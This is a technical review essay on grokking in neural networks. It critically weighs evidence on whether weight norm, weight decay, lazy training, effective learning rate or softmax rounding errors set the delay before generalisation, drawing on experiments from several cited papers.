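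### Generalising with smaller weights

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest theoretical reason to expect the norm to fall. It describes a network as a mixture of circuits, internal mechanisms that each turn an input into scores for the possible answers. One kind of circuit memorises the training examples and another computes the general rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm.

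Efficiency matters because cross-entropy and weight decay push the size of the weights in opposite directions. After a network has classified every training example correctly, larger scores still lower the cross-entropy by making the answers more confident, so the gradient keeps enlarging the weights while decay shrinks them. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, training can reduce both the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. Grokking results if the generalising circuit is also slower to learn.

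A small calculation shows how the balance works. Suppose the generalising circuit contributes $g$ to the correct score on each training example and the memorising circuit contributes $m$. In a ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying a circuit's output by $g$ takes weights $g^{1/\kappa}$ times as large. If the circuits use separate weights, the squared norm is

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=P_G^2\,g^{2/\kappa}+P_M^2\,m^{2/\kappa},$$

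where $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the norms that each circuit needs for a score of 1. Let the memorising circuit need twice the norm. With κ = 1, the cheapest way to reach a given total score takes 80% of it from the generalising circuit and 20% from the memorising one. With κ = 2 or more, the cheapest way uses the generalising circuit alone.

Varma and colleagues simulated a model of this kind. It grokked when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to be learned. When the two circuits were learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

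The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so it needs a larger norm as the training set grows, whereas a circuit that computes the sum does not. Memorising therefore needs a smaller norm than computing the sum only when the training set is below some critical size.

Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113 with AdamW. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels, and the general rule by training on large datasets and keeping only the networks in which the rule accounted for over 95% of the size of the scores. As the number of training examples grew, the weight norm for scores of a given size rose in the memorising networks and stayed level in the generalising ones, though it varied a good deal between random seeds.

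"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" uses the critical dataset size to predict two effects that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. To test for one of them, "ungrokking", they trained networks on the full addition table until the networks answered every sum correctly, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the excluded sums dropped to nearly zero. The drop occurred at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay tested. The theory predicts this because the strength of weight decay does not change which circuit needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same outputs.

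The other effect is "semi-grokking", a late rise to partial accuracy when the two circuits need about the same weight norm to produce the same outputs. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 sums, at least six clearly ended this way, including one with 83% test accuracy. Under the theory, semi-grokking can happen but doesn't have to, so ungrokking is the better evidence.

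These results support the idea that weight decay favours whichever solution needs less norm. They also count against the claim that a low norm is sufficient for generalisation. With too few examples, memorising them takes less norm than learning the general rule, so weight decay moves the network away from the rule. The results don't show whether grokking needs a falling norm, because all these networks were trained with weight decay.

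Varma and colleagues also reverse the order of events in Liu and colleagues' account. They argue that the norm falls because a circuit that produces the same outputs with a smaller weight norm has taken over, so the fall could be a result of generalisation rather than its cause.

### Holding the norm in place

In their preprint *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues controlled the norm directly to test whether it is a cause. Their main network had an embedding layer followed by 256 hidden neurons. They trained it on addition modulo 59, using AdamW with λ = 1 and, by default, η = 0.001.

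When the norm was left free, it peaked early in training and then fell, and test accuracy reached 90% when the norm had come down to about 55. That value varied by only 1–2% when the training share changed from 30% to 65% of the table, so it looks like a threshold that the network has to cross, but one that depends on weight decay. Networks grokked at a norm of about 49 with λ = 3 and about 63 with λ = 0.3.

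They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and training examples. From a fixed point in the run, after the network had fitted its training data, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 random seeds.

| Held norm | Relative to the free value | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.008 |
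|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 16,893 |

A few of the networks included in the median of 27,925 had not generalised when training stopped at step 30,000, so the median is slightly too low.

Networks generalised at every norm in the table, including one 30% above the value at which they normally grok. The norm therefore does not have to fall during the delay, and there is no single threshold that it has to cross. The timing claim does much better. If ρ is the held norm relative to the free value, the time to generalise follows

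$$T\propto e^{k\rho},$$

with $k\approx7.6$ for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25. Raising the held norm by a tenth of its free value therefore slightly more than doubles the time. Above that range, the time still grows but more slowly than the formula predicts. Four moduli from 41 to 71 gave similar exponents, averaging about 7.5.

With the weight norm held at 0.85 times its free value, networks trained on a fifth modulus, 31, fitted their training data but did not generalise before training ended. This is another counterexample to the claim that a low norm is sufficient for generalisation. Truong and colleagues suggest that this norm was too small for the network to form the general solution efficiently.

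Two controls make the timing result more convincing. Networks held at ρ = 1 took about as long to generalise as networks left alone, which suggests that constant rescaling does not itself slow training. When Truong and colleagues instead rescaled the weights once, to a norm between 0.7 and 1.3 times the free value, and then let the norm move again, the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal.

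In another, weaker control, Truong and colleagues compared the held networks with free ones trained at weight decays from λ = 1 to λ = 8. Holding the norm low sped up generalisation about as much as stronger decay did, so they do not claim this as a separate effect. They claim that no amount of weight decay could reproduce the slow, high-norm runs, but they did not include decay weaker than λ = 1 in this comparison. Elsewhere in the preprint, they report that free networks with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of 63, the same norm as in the third row of the table, so weak decay might reproduce part of the delay.

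A more important problem is that holding the norm high also enlarges the network's outputs. This network multiplies its input by three weight matrices, so weights 10% larger make its outputs roughly a third larger. Larger outputs make training lazier, and Kumar and colleagues would expect lazier training to delay generalisation. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to hold the norm high and shrink the outputs to compensate.

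Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, breaks this link between weights and outputs. In a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, the time to generalise depended even more steeply on the norm, with an exponent of about 15. In a transformer with it, the total norm at grokking varied widely, and holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed generalisation by at most a factor of about two. Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm controls the timing when it sets the scale of the network's function. This is also consistent with output size being the real cause.

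The claim is even weaker for sparse parity. Holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening weight decay, and the norm at which networks grokked changed with the amount of training data.

### Networks that grok as their norm rises

Kumar and colleagues had already found networks whose norm rises as they grok. The clearest example is a network they trained on addition modulo 23. It received each number as a list of 23 zeros and ones, and had 100 hidden neurons and 23 outputs. They trained it on 90% of the 529 sums with squared error and plain gradient descent, using a learning rate of 100 and no weight decay. The norm rose during training, and the test loss still fell late. They saw the same curves with most other moduli they tried, and the norm also rose in their polynomial regression task.

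This shows that the weight norm does not always fall during grokking, so a falling norm is not necessary. Liu and colleagues' account allows the norm to rise when a network starts with weights that are too small, but it predicts no delay in generalisation in that case.

However, this network trained on most of the table, whereas Power and colleagues saw delays mainly with small training sets. Its test set also had only about 53 sums. The result shows that grokking can occur without a falling norm, but a falling norm may still be involved in the delays seen with weight decay.

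Truong and colleagues describe two further studies with similar results. In *Progress measures for grokking on real-world tasks* (2024), Golechha reported grokking on MNIST and IMDb at weight norms outside the expected range, even without weight decay and while the norm was increasing. He concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it. Liu and colleagues built their case partly on these two datasets, so the results are direct evidence against the claim that their mechanism is necessary there. The results don't show whether a larger norm would lengthen the delay.

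In *Grokking beyond the Euclidean norm of model parameters* (2025), Notsawo and colleagues induced grokking by favouring properties other than a small weight norm, such as mostly zero weights or low-rank matrices. The weight norm often grew while their networks generalised. Some pressure towards a simpler solution may therefore be enough to cause grokking, even if it does not reduce the norm.

Other researchers have found weight decay harder to do without. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, matched each phase of grokking in their transformers to a bend in the curve of the weight norm. These networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other regularisation. Lyu and colleagues found that their two-layer networks eventually generalised perfectly without decay, but test accuracy no longer rose sharply.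 Depending on the network, decay can thus be necessary for generalisation itself or only for an abrupt rise in test accuracy.

Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, regression cannot grok without weight decay. This appears to contradict the polynomial regression experiment of Kumar and colleagues. The disagreement may be over what counts as fitting the training data. With squared error, the gradient is zero once the network fits every example exactly, so without decay the weights stop changing and the test loss cannot improve. Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit in their networks as imperfect, and the remaining training error can keep changing the weights.

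With cross-entropy, the gradient never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so a network can keep changing after it classifies every training example correctly. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself then favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. They call their explanation incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, claim to refute the idea that generalisation depends on weight decay or a smaller norm. They trained one-layer transformers with Adam and no weight decay, and the norm rose continuously as the networks generalised. But these networks were also students of a teacher, a transformer that had already grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113. The students worked modulo 107 and trained partly to match the teacher's output probabilities. With this help they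 generalised from 20% of the table, which was too little for networks trained without a teacher.

The experiment shows that a network can reach a general solution with a larger norm than it started with, but it is poor evidence about ordinary grokking because the teacher supplied information that a network normally has to learn. When Singh and colleagues removed the teacher and trained on 30% of the table, only the networks with weight decay grokked within 15,000 iterations.

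### Equal norms and different results

Another way to test the weight-norm explanation is to compare networks that have the same norm but generalise differently. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) did this with ReLU networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers trained on MNIST. They multiplied the starting weights by 8 and used a weight decay of 0.01. At each depth, they compared two networks trained on different numbers of images. The two networks' weight norms fell smoothly and largely overlapped, although their test accuracies followed different paths.

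Feature rank was a better guide to when the networks generalised. It is the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary appreciably. On small training sets, feature rank began to fall when test accuracy began to rise. With 7,000 images, the test accuracy of the deeper networks rose in two stages. In the 12-layer network, feature rank rose during the first stage and fell during the second.

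These results show that the norm alone does not determine when a network generalises. But the norm fell in both networks, so it may still have to fall for a network to generalise. The results are also consistent with the account by Liu and colleagues, who found that more data widens the range of norms at which a network generalises. Two networks could then follow the same norm curve and enter that range at different times.

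One of Fan and colleagues' comparisons is harder to reconcile with the timing claim. With 5,000 images, a 12-layer network with weight decay λ = 0.01 grokked, while one with λ = 0.005 generalised without a delay. On that claim, weaker decay should have made the norm fall more slowly and lengthened the delay. With 2,000 images the order was as expected, because the network with weaker decay did not generalise at all.

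Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, matched the starting norm and changed which connections the network had. They trained a dense network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, deleted the 60% of its weights with the smallest absolute values, returned the rest to their starting values and trained the network again. The sparse network's test accuracy rose at nearly the same time as its training accuracy.

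Deleting weights also lowers the norm, so the sparse network was compared with a dense network whose starting weights had been shrunk to give it the same norm. The dense network generalised much later. Having fewer connections was not enough either. When four other methods, including random choice, were used to delete the same share of weights before training, none of the resulting networks generalised faster than the original dense network. The advantage therefore came from which connections remained.

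This refutes the claim that the starting norm determines the delay, but it is weaker evidence about the norm during training, because Minegishi and colleagues matched the norms only at the start. Afterwards, each network's norm still fell as its test accuracy rose, and all the norms ended at similar values. Truong and colleagues later found that a single change to the norm has almost no lasting effect, so matching the starting norm is a weak test of the timing claim.

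Minegishi and colleagues also used a network that had already solved the task to choose the connections, so the choice carried information about the solution. When they chose the connections earlier, before the original network had generalised, the sparse network did not fully generalise.

In another experiment, they started from a network that had memorised its training data, froze its weights and trained only the choice of which weights to delete. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 passes through the data. They take this as evidence that finding the right structure is enough for generalisation. But deleting a weight is the same as setting it to zero, so the network's norm also fell. The experiment shows that a network can generalise without gradually shrinking each weight, but it doesn't show whether the total norm has to fall.

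Another run gives better evidence against the need for weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues trained a network with 81% of its weights deleted and no decay, and it generalised fully. They conclude that decay serves to help find the right connections, and that the network no longer needs it once they are found.

### The size of each step relative to the weights

The norm could also affect timing indirectly, by changing how much each training step alters the network. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues argue that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the size of the weights.

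The idea is exact for a network whose outputs stay the same when all its weights are multiplied by a constant $c$. Multiplying the weights by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$, so a gradient step changes the weights $1/c^2$ times as much relative to their size. The effective learning rate is therefore $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Adam's steps depend much less on the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is about $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$. In either case, weight decay raises the effective learning rate by shrinking the weights. Raising $\eta$ should then work equally well without any fall in the norm.

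Lyle and colleagues tested whether the norm has to fall using transformers trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117. They tried a range of learning rates and weight decays, first letting the norm change freely and then regularly rescaling the weights to keep it roughly constant. The rescaled networks generalised quickly with every random seed. The networks without rescaling needed strong weight decay to do so as reliably, and the learning rate affected them more than weight decay did. The rescaled runs, like those in which Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed, contradict the claim that the norm has to fall.

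With layer normalisation added, networks with a constant weight norm no longer generalised, even at a high effective learning rate. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation step, which made the inputs to the attention layer too large and the layer hard to train. The networks generalised once weight decay could shrink the normalisation layers' scale parameters, which set the size of those inputs. So in this architecture the scale parameters had to shrink, even though the norm of the main weights stayed constant.

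With that correction in place, Lyle and colleagues could choose when a network grokked. They trained it for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking, then raised the rate. Raising it to 0.01 changed the features and produced grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did neither. Changing the learning rate alone can therefore end the delay, with the norm held constant.

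The table from Truong and colleagues shows that the effective learning rate, $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$, also explains only part of the timing. This ratio is about 30% higher with a norm of 71.0 and η = 0.002 than with a norm of 46.4 and η = 0.001. If only the ratio mattered, the high-norm network should generalise sooner, but it took 23,168 steps, compared with 1,492 for the other. Neither that network nor the first transformer of Lyle and colleagues had layer normalisation, so changing the norm also changed the outputs. The norm seems to affect the timing through both the output scale and the relative size of each step.

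### Rounding errors in the softmax

Large outputs can also stop training through rounding error. Classifiers usually turn their scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one scores 17 higher. The other answer's probability is then about 0.00000004, which is so small that adding it to 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic still gives 1. The computed probability of the correct answer is therefore exactly 1, the loss is exactly zero, and the part of the gradient that comes from the correct answer disappears.

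A network that has memorised its training data can reach this point because larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. Weight decay limits the scores and so keeps the gradient from vanishing. In this explanation, which Singh and colleagues attribute to *Grokking at the edge of numerical stability* by Prieto and colleagues (2025), weight decay mainly prevents floating-point errors. The norm would then matter only because large weights produce large scores, and a network whose output function was less prone to these errors would not need its norm to fall.

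Prieto and colleagues proposed such a function, StableMax. It replaces $e^z$ with

$$s(z)=\begin{cases}z+1 & \text{if } z\ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-z} & \text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

With scores of 17 and 0, softmax makes the leading answer about 24 million times as likely as the other, while StableMax makes it 18 times as likely, so the smaller term is not lost to rounding. Singh and colleagues report that their transformers grokked in around 6,000 iterations with StableMax, whereas earlier work had needed tens of thousands. These results come from different studies, so other settings may have contributed.

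Their own results suggest that preventing rounding errors is not enough for grokking. Even with StableMax, the networks without weight decay or a teacher failed to grok within 15,000 iterations, while those with decay succeeded. Either decay did something besides preventing rounding errors in these runs, or the networks without it needed much longer. Rounding in the softmax also cannot explain grokking in networks trained with squared error, which have no softmax. These include the modulo-23 network of Kumar and colleagues and the MNIST networks of Fan and colleagues.

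## What sets the length of the delay

If weight decay drives a network towards the solution that generalises, cutting it to a tenth should make the delay about ten times as long. Experiments roughly confirm this, and supporters of the weight-norm and feature-learning accounts each cite the result as evidence for their own account.

### The inverse law

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, using AdamW with η = 0.001. The number of steps needed to reach a set test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random seeds consistently took longer than others, but this relationship held for each.

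On MNIST, with 1,000 images and starting weights nine times the usual size, the law held over a narrower range, from about λ = 0.1 to λ = 1. Stronger decay disrupted training. With weaker decay, the networks generalised sooner than the law predicts, and Liu and colleagues suggest that implicit regularisation may have helped.

This could happen if some other pressure moves the network in the same direction as weight decay, at a rate equivalent to an extra decay of λ₀. The formula would then change slightly, making the delay proportional to 1/(λ + λ₀). With an invented value of λ₀ = 0.05, cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the delay by 7, but cutting λ again to 0.01 multiplies the delay by only 2.5. With no weight decay, the delay is still finite, as it was in the experiment on molecules.

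The inverse law can be explained simply without the weight norm. Once a network has fitted its training data, the training gradient mostly just corrects small departures from the fit, and weight decay causes the rest of the movement. Halving λ moves the network along nearly the same path at half the speed. The norm, the kernel and the test loss all change along that path, so each takes twice as long to reach a given value. The law is therefore good evidence that weight decay drives the network after the fit, but it can't show which of these changes produces generalisation.

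### Weight decay as a way out of lazy training

Kumar and colleagues derive the same law from feature learning, in an argument they call speculative. Lazy training requires the weights to move together in a way that leaves the kernel unchanged. Weight decay shrinks every weight regardless of its role, so it disrupts this coordinated movement and pushes the network out of the lazy regime. They cite a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (*On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, 2020) that weight decay changes the kernel at a rate proportional to λ. If the network can't generalise until the kernel changes, the delay should be proportional to 1/λ.

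Liu and colleagues cite the same paper in support of their own view, because it also reports that the number of steps to the best test performance is proportional to 1/λ.

The kernel argument is incomplete because the kernel's rate of change gives a timescale for the features to improve but doesn't show that they will. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ and the kernel by $c^{2(L-1)}$. Weight decay alone therefore shrinks every kernel entry by the same factor, at a rate proportional to λ. If the sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 were no more similar than any other pair before the shrinking, they are no more similar afterwards. The features improve only if the gradient, while restoring the fit, changes the weights unevenly and in a useful direction.

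Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which laziness and weight decay have opposite effects on the delay. A network with weight decay λ = 1 and output scale α = 0.5 generalised after a long delay. Raising λ to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. They take this to mean that laziness can compensate for stronger decay.

How strongly the result favours them depends on the learning rate. Suppose first that it stayed at 0.001. In a three-layer ReLU network, multiplying the output by 2.8 is equivalent to multiplying the weights by about 1.4, and the norm formula then gives an extra delay of

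$$\frac{\ln 2.8}{3\times0.001\times5}\approx 70\text{ steps}.$$

A transformer would not follow this calculation exactly, but 70 steps is far too few to restore a long delay, so the simple norm formula would have failed.

However, Kumar and colleagues recommend dividing the learning rate η by α² whenever α changes, and they do not report the learning rates for this experiment. If they did so here, they divided η by 7.8 when they raised α from 0.5 to 1.4. The product ηλ would then have fallen to about 0.64 of its value in the original run, and the norm formula would predict a delay about 1.6 times as long. In that case, both accounts predict that the delay returns. Repeating the experiment with η fixed would distinguish between them.

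### Theories with an early and a late solution

Several theories combine the two accounts. In these theories, training first reaches a solution that uses the initial features, and weight decay then slowly moves the network towards one with a smaller norm.

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues on classifiers is of this kind. It concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power $c^L$. A short calculation shows where its timescale comes from. Let $r$ be the weight norm relative to its standard starting value. To change the output by a fixed amount, the direction of the weights has to change by an amount proportional to $r^{-L}$. With $L=3$ and $r=10$, a change of about a thousandth is enough, whereas near $r=1$ the direction, and the features with it, must change substantially. Starting from $r=s$, weight decay reaches $r=1$ at time

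$$t\approx\frac{\ln s}{\lambda}.$$

This is Liu and colleagues' delay formula in continuous time, but here the norm matters because it controls how lazy the network is, and lazy training ends at $r=1$.

After that transition, training favours a large margin, meaning the correct answer's score leads the others by as much as possible for a given weight norm. In a homogeneous network, this is equivalent to minimising the norm for a given lead.

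The transition is sharp relative to the delay before it only when $\ln s$ is large. Whatever the starting scale, the norm takes a time of $1/\lambda$ to fall by a factor of $e$, so the change from lazy to rich training should take about that long. The delay before the change is $(\ln s)/\lambda$. With $s=9$, as in the MNIST experiment above, the delay is only about twice as long as the change. The theorem describes the limit of very large starting weights, and most experiments are not close to that limit.

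The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues is more general. It concerns gradient flow on a training loss $F$ with weight decay:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla F(w)-\lambda w .$$

They assume that $F$ is smooth and that, without weight decay, the weights would stay bounded and training would end in a smooth valley of local minima, where the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction out of the valley. Under these assumptions, the fast phase approaches training without decay as λ tends to zero.

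To see the slow phase, they measure time as $\tau=\lambda t$. As λ tends to zero, the path becomes

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau}=-P(w)\,w ,$$

where $P(w)$ keeps only the part of the movement that lies along the valley. The path begins where training without decay would have ended. Since λ has disappeared from the equation, the network reaches any given point on the path at a fixed value of τ, and so at a time proportional to 1/λ. This makes the earlier argument about speed precise. For Boursier and colleagues, grokking is a case in which the order of two limits matters: removing the decay and then training forever gives the early solution, while training forever and then reducing the decay gives the late one.

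The two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ with target $Sx$ shows both phases. The valley consists of all pairs with $ab=S$. The training gradient does not change $a^2-b^2$, and weight decay shrinks it as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Once the network is in the valley,

$$a^2+b^2=\sqrt{(a_0^2-b_0^2)^2e^{-4\lambda t}+4S^2},$$

where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the weights on arrival. With $S=1$, $a_0=10$ and $b_0=0.1$, the squared norm falls from about 100 towards a minimum of 2. It reaches 2.1 at a time of 2.53/λ. Uniform shrinking would get there at 1.93/λ, but it would spoil the fit on the way.

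In this network, the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=(a^2+b^2)\,xx'.$$

In this example, the squared norm equals the size of the kernel, so measuring the timing could not show which of them mattered. The example is also too simple to show grokking, because every solution in the valley computes the same function. In a larger network, the norm and the kernel can change differently, but still on the same timescale.

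Boursier and colleagues place work by Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) in the same family. That work also describes a network that quickly approaches the kernel solution and later moves to one that generalises better.

These theories remove much of the conflict between the accounts, at least for networks with large starting weights and small weight decay. The weight norm determines how long the delay lasts, and leaving the lazy regime allows the network to learn better features. The theories do not cover networks that grok without weight decay, whose delay must depend on something other than λ.

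### The norm-separation law

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong and colleagues go further and claim to predict the delay from measurements of the norm. Their law states that

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}\right).$$

$T_{\text{mem}}$ and $T_{\text{grok}}$ are the steps at which training and test accuracy pass 99%. $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its training data, $V_{\text{post}}$ is the squared norm after the network has generalised, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm falls. The symbol Θ means the two sides agree up to constant factors. The law does not predict $V_{\text{mem}}$, $V_{\text{post}}$ or γ. Truong and colleagues measure the norms and fit γ to the run.

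They describe their fitted rate of 1.41ηλ for the squared norm as faster than weight decay alone and attribute this to AdamW's adaptive steps. But weight decay multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ at each step, and so the squared norm by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, a rate of about 2ηλ. The squared norm therefore fell more slowly than it would have under decay alone. This would be expected under the theory of Boursier and colleagues, because the training gradient opposes any shrinking that worsens the fit.

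Truong and colleagues report 293 training runs, most of them on one-layer transformers trained on half of the modular addition table. Their runs at different weight decays can be compared directly with the simpler law. The table gives averages over ten seeds. The delays are approximate because they are worked back from the paper's adjusted times, shown in the last column.

| λ | Steps to generalise | Delay after fitting | λ × delay | λ × delay ÷ log of norm ratio |
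|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 1,210 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 4,190 | 1,260 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 1,070 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 990 | 990 | 434 |

The fourth column should be constant if the delay is proportional to 1/λ, and the last column should vary less than the fourth if the norm-separation law is better. The largest value in the fourth column is 1.27 times the smallest, compared with 1.44 times in the last, so including the norm ratio made the fit worse. Truong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they compare their adjusted time with the total number of steps to generalise, which includes the time to fit the training data.

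The norm ratio predicts the delay better across tasks. The next table compares measured delays with the formula's predictions at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The predictions for multiplication follow from the average norms and rates in the paper.

| Task | Modulus | Measured delay | Delay from formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53 | 2,086 | 1,679 |
| Addition | 97 | 950 | 1,322 |
| Addition | 127 | 585 | 1,004 |
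| Multiplication | 53 | 4,280 | about 2,060 |
| Multiplication | 97 | 3,320 | about 2,050 |

The formula puts the five cases in the right order, but the measured delays differ by a factor of seven and the predicted ones by only a factor of two. Something besides the norm ratio must account for most of the variation. For addition, the amount of data may be one reason. More data usually shortens the delay, and half the table contains about 1,400 sums for modulus 53 and about 8,100 for modulus 127.

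The learning rate poses a larger problem for the law, which implies that halving η should roughly double the delay. When Truong and colleagues reduced η by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time to generalise rose by a factor of about 120, from 840 to about 100,000 steps. They report that a straight line fits this time against 1/η well ($R^2=0.92$), but the line has an intercept of about −10,700 steps and predicts a time of about −5,400 steps at η = 0.002. They suggest that the norm ratio may also depend on the learning rate. Since the law uses only the logarithm of that ratio, the ratio would have to change enormously to explain the extra delay.

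### Predicting a delay before it ends

Truong and colleagues also turn their law into a method for deciding how long to keep training. Once a network has fitted its training data, they follow its squared norm for another 100 steps and fit the curve

$$V_t=A\rho^t+C .$$

They use $1-\rho$ as γ and the floor $C$ as the estimate of $V_{\text{post}}$. If $V_{\text{mem}}$ is much larger than $C$, the squared norm on the curve at the predicted delay is almost exactly $2C$. The formula can't give the time at which the norm reaches the floor, because a curve of this shape never reaches it.

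Across 60 seeds, the predicted delay was wrong by 34.6% on average and was too long for 57 of them. Most networks therefore generalised while the fitted curve was still above twice its floor. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a network has to travel the whole distance between the two norms before it can generalise.

All 60 runs used the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay, and their delays varied by only about 19% around the average. If the delays were roughly normally distributed, guessing the average every time would give a typical error of about 15%, less than half the formula's error. The formula doesn't need earlier runs, though, and every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual delay. It may be useful for setting a training budget, but these tests don't show that it can explain why one network takes longer than another.

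### What the proof of the law assumes

The proof assumes that once the network has fitted the training data, its features stay fixed and its output is linear in its weights. Truong and colleagues justify this with a result for very wide networks in the lazy regime. They estimate that the result requires a width well above 2,000, but their transformer had a width of 128. They reply that the exponential curve fits the norm almost perfectly. However, a norm can fall exponentially whether or not the features are changing, so the fit is not evidence for the assumption. The assumption also fits poorly with the theory that the network replaces a lookup table with a set of waves, since the waves are new features.

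The paper presents another theorem as a proof that grokking requires $V_{\text{mem}}$ to exceed $V_{\text{post}}$ when a network trains with weight decay. The proof's last step rules out only a delay "under the norm-separation mechanism", so a delay could still have another cause.

The law may fail for one of their own results. With λ = 2, the average squared norm was about 600 both when the networks had fitted their training data and afterwards, so the law predicts almost no delay. Yet three of the ten networks generalised, after about 43,700 steps on average. Unless those three also took tens of thousands of steps to fit their training data, the law's prediction is wrong for them.

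The experiments on sparse parity support the theorem better. In 15 runs, the squared norm rose after the networks had fitted their data, by an average of 64% to 97% depending on the number of inputs. As the theory predicts, no run showed a delay. However, the result depends on the settings, because Chou and colleagues found delayed generalisation on sparse parity.

The law also does not apply to a network that never fits its training data. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, plain stochastic gradient descent shrank the weights almost to zero before the network had learned anything. With AdamW, no network generalised at λ = 5. At λ = 0.01 and below, none generalised within 15,000 steps, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the lack of a norm gap. A simpler explanation is that the runs were too short. Using the inverse law to extrapolate from the delay measured at λ = 0.1 gives a delay of about 120,000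 steps at λ = 0.01.

The evidence for the law comes from small transformers on modular arithmetic, trained using AdamW with λ between 0.1 and 1. Within that range, the inverse dependence on λ is well supported. The dependence on the norm ratio has the right direction but is too weak to explain the differences between tasks.

### Where the accounts make different predictions

One informative experiment would be to vary the output scale α while keeping η, λ and the starting weights fixed. How the delay grows with α would be more informative than the fact that it changes. If weight decay ends the lazy phase, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, the delay should grow with the logarithm of α. For a three-layer homogeneous network with ηλ = 0.001, multiplying α by ten would add about 770 steps. If the training gradient itself changes the features, as in the networks that Kumar and colleagues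 trained without decay, the delay could grow much faster. If η were also divided by α², as in their runs, a tenfold increase in α could make the delay roughly ten times as long.

The accounts also make different predictions about what stays constant when λ changes. If a network generalises on reaching a particular norm, that norm should not depend on λ. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the norm at which networks generalised fell as λ rose. This counts against a fixed threshold, though stronger decay may also have changed the path the networks took during training. If a network instead generalises when its features become good enough, kernel-task alignment at the time test loss falls should vary less than the norm does. Measuring both in the same runs, over a wide range of λ and $s$, would allow a direct comparison.

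A further test would change only the labels. Kumar and colleagues did this without weight decay, using labels that suited the initial kernel to different degrees. With weight decay, the norm account predicts that the labels affect the delay only by changing the norm at which the network generalises. Researchers could find that norm before the main run by using the reduced loss curves of Liu and colleagues. If the network generalised in the same range of norms for two sets of labels but after different delays, the norm formula would be incomplete.

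Some interventions that seem decisive would not show which account is right. Truong and colleagues describe work by Yıldırım (2026), who fixed the length of a transformer's internal activations, normalised its output weights and fixed the scale of its scores. On addition modulo 113, the network generalised about 22 times sooner at a learning rate of 0.0001, and without weight decay it generalised with no delay. The changes prevent the network from memorising by using large weights, but they also limit the size of its output, which makes training less lazy. The same changes did not speed up learning when the task was combining reorderings of five objects, so limiting scale is not enough for every task.

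If the phase transition depends on noise carrying neurons over a barrier, the delay could vary widely between runs, because the waiting time for a single random crossing usually varies by about as much as its average. The 60 delays measured by Truong and colleagues varied by only 19%, which looks more like a steady drift. This is weak evidence against a barrier, because many neurons crossing independently could also produce a predictable delay, and the transformers Truong and colleagues studied were not trained with the noise that Rubin and colleagues used.

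The explanations differ most clearly for a network whose features cannot change. If researchers replaced a network with its linear approximation and trained that with weight decay, the account of Kumar and colleagues would predict no late improvement from new features, but the weight norm could still fall. In linear regression with more weights than examples, the training gradient never changes the part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training outputs. Weight decay shrinks that part at the rate ηλ, and the test loss can fall as it shrinks.

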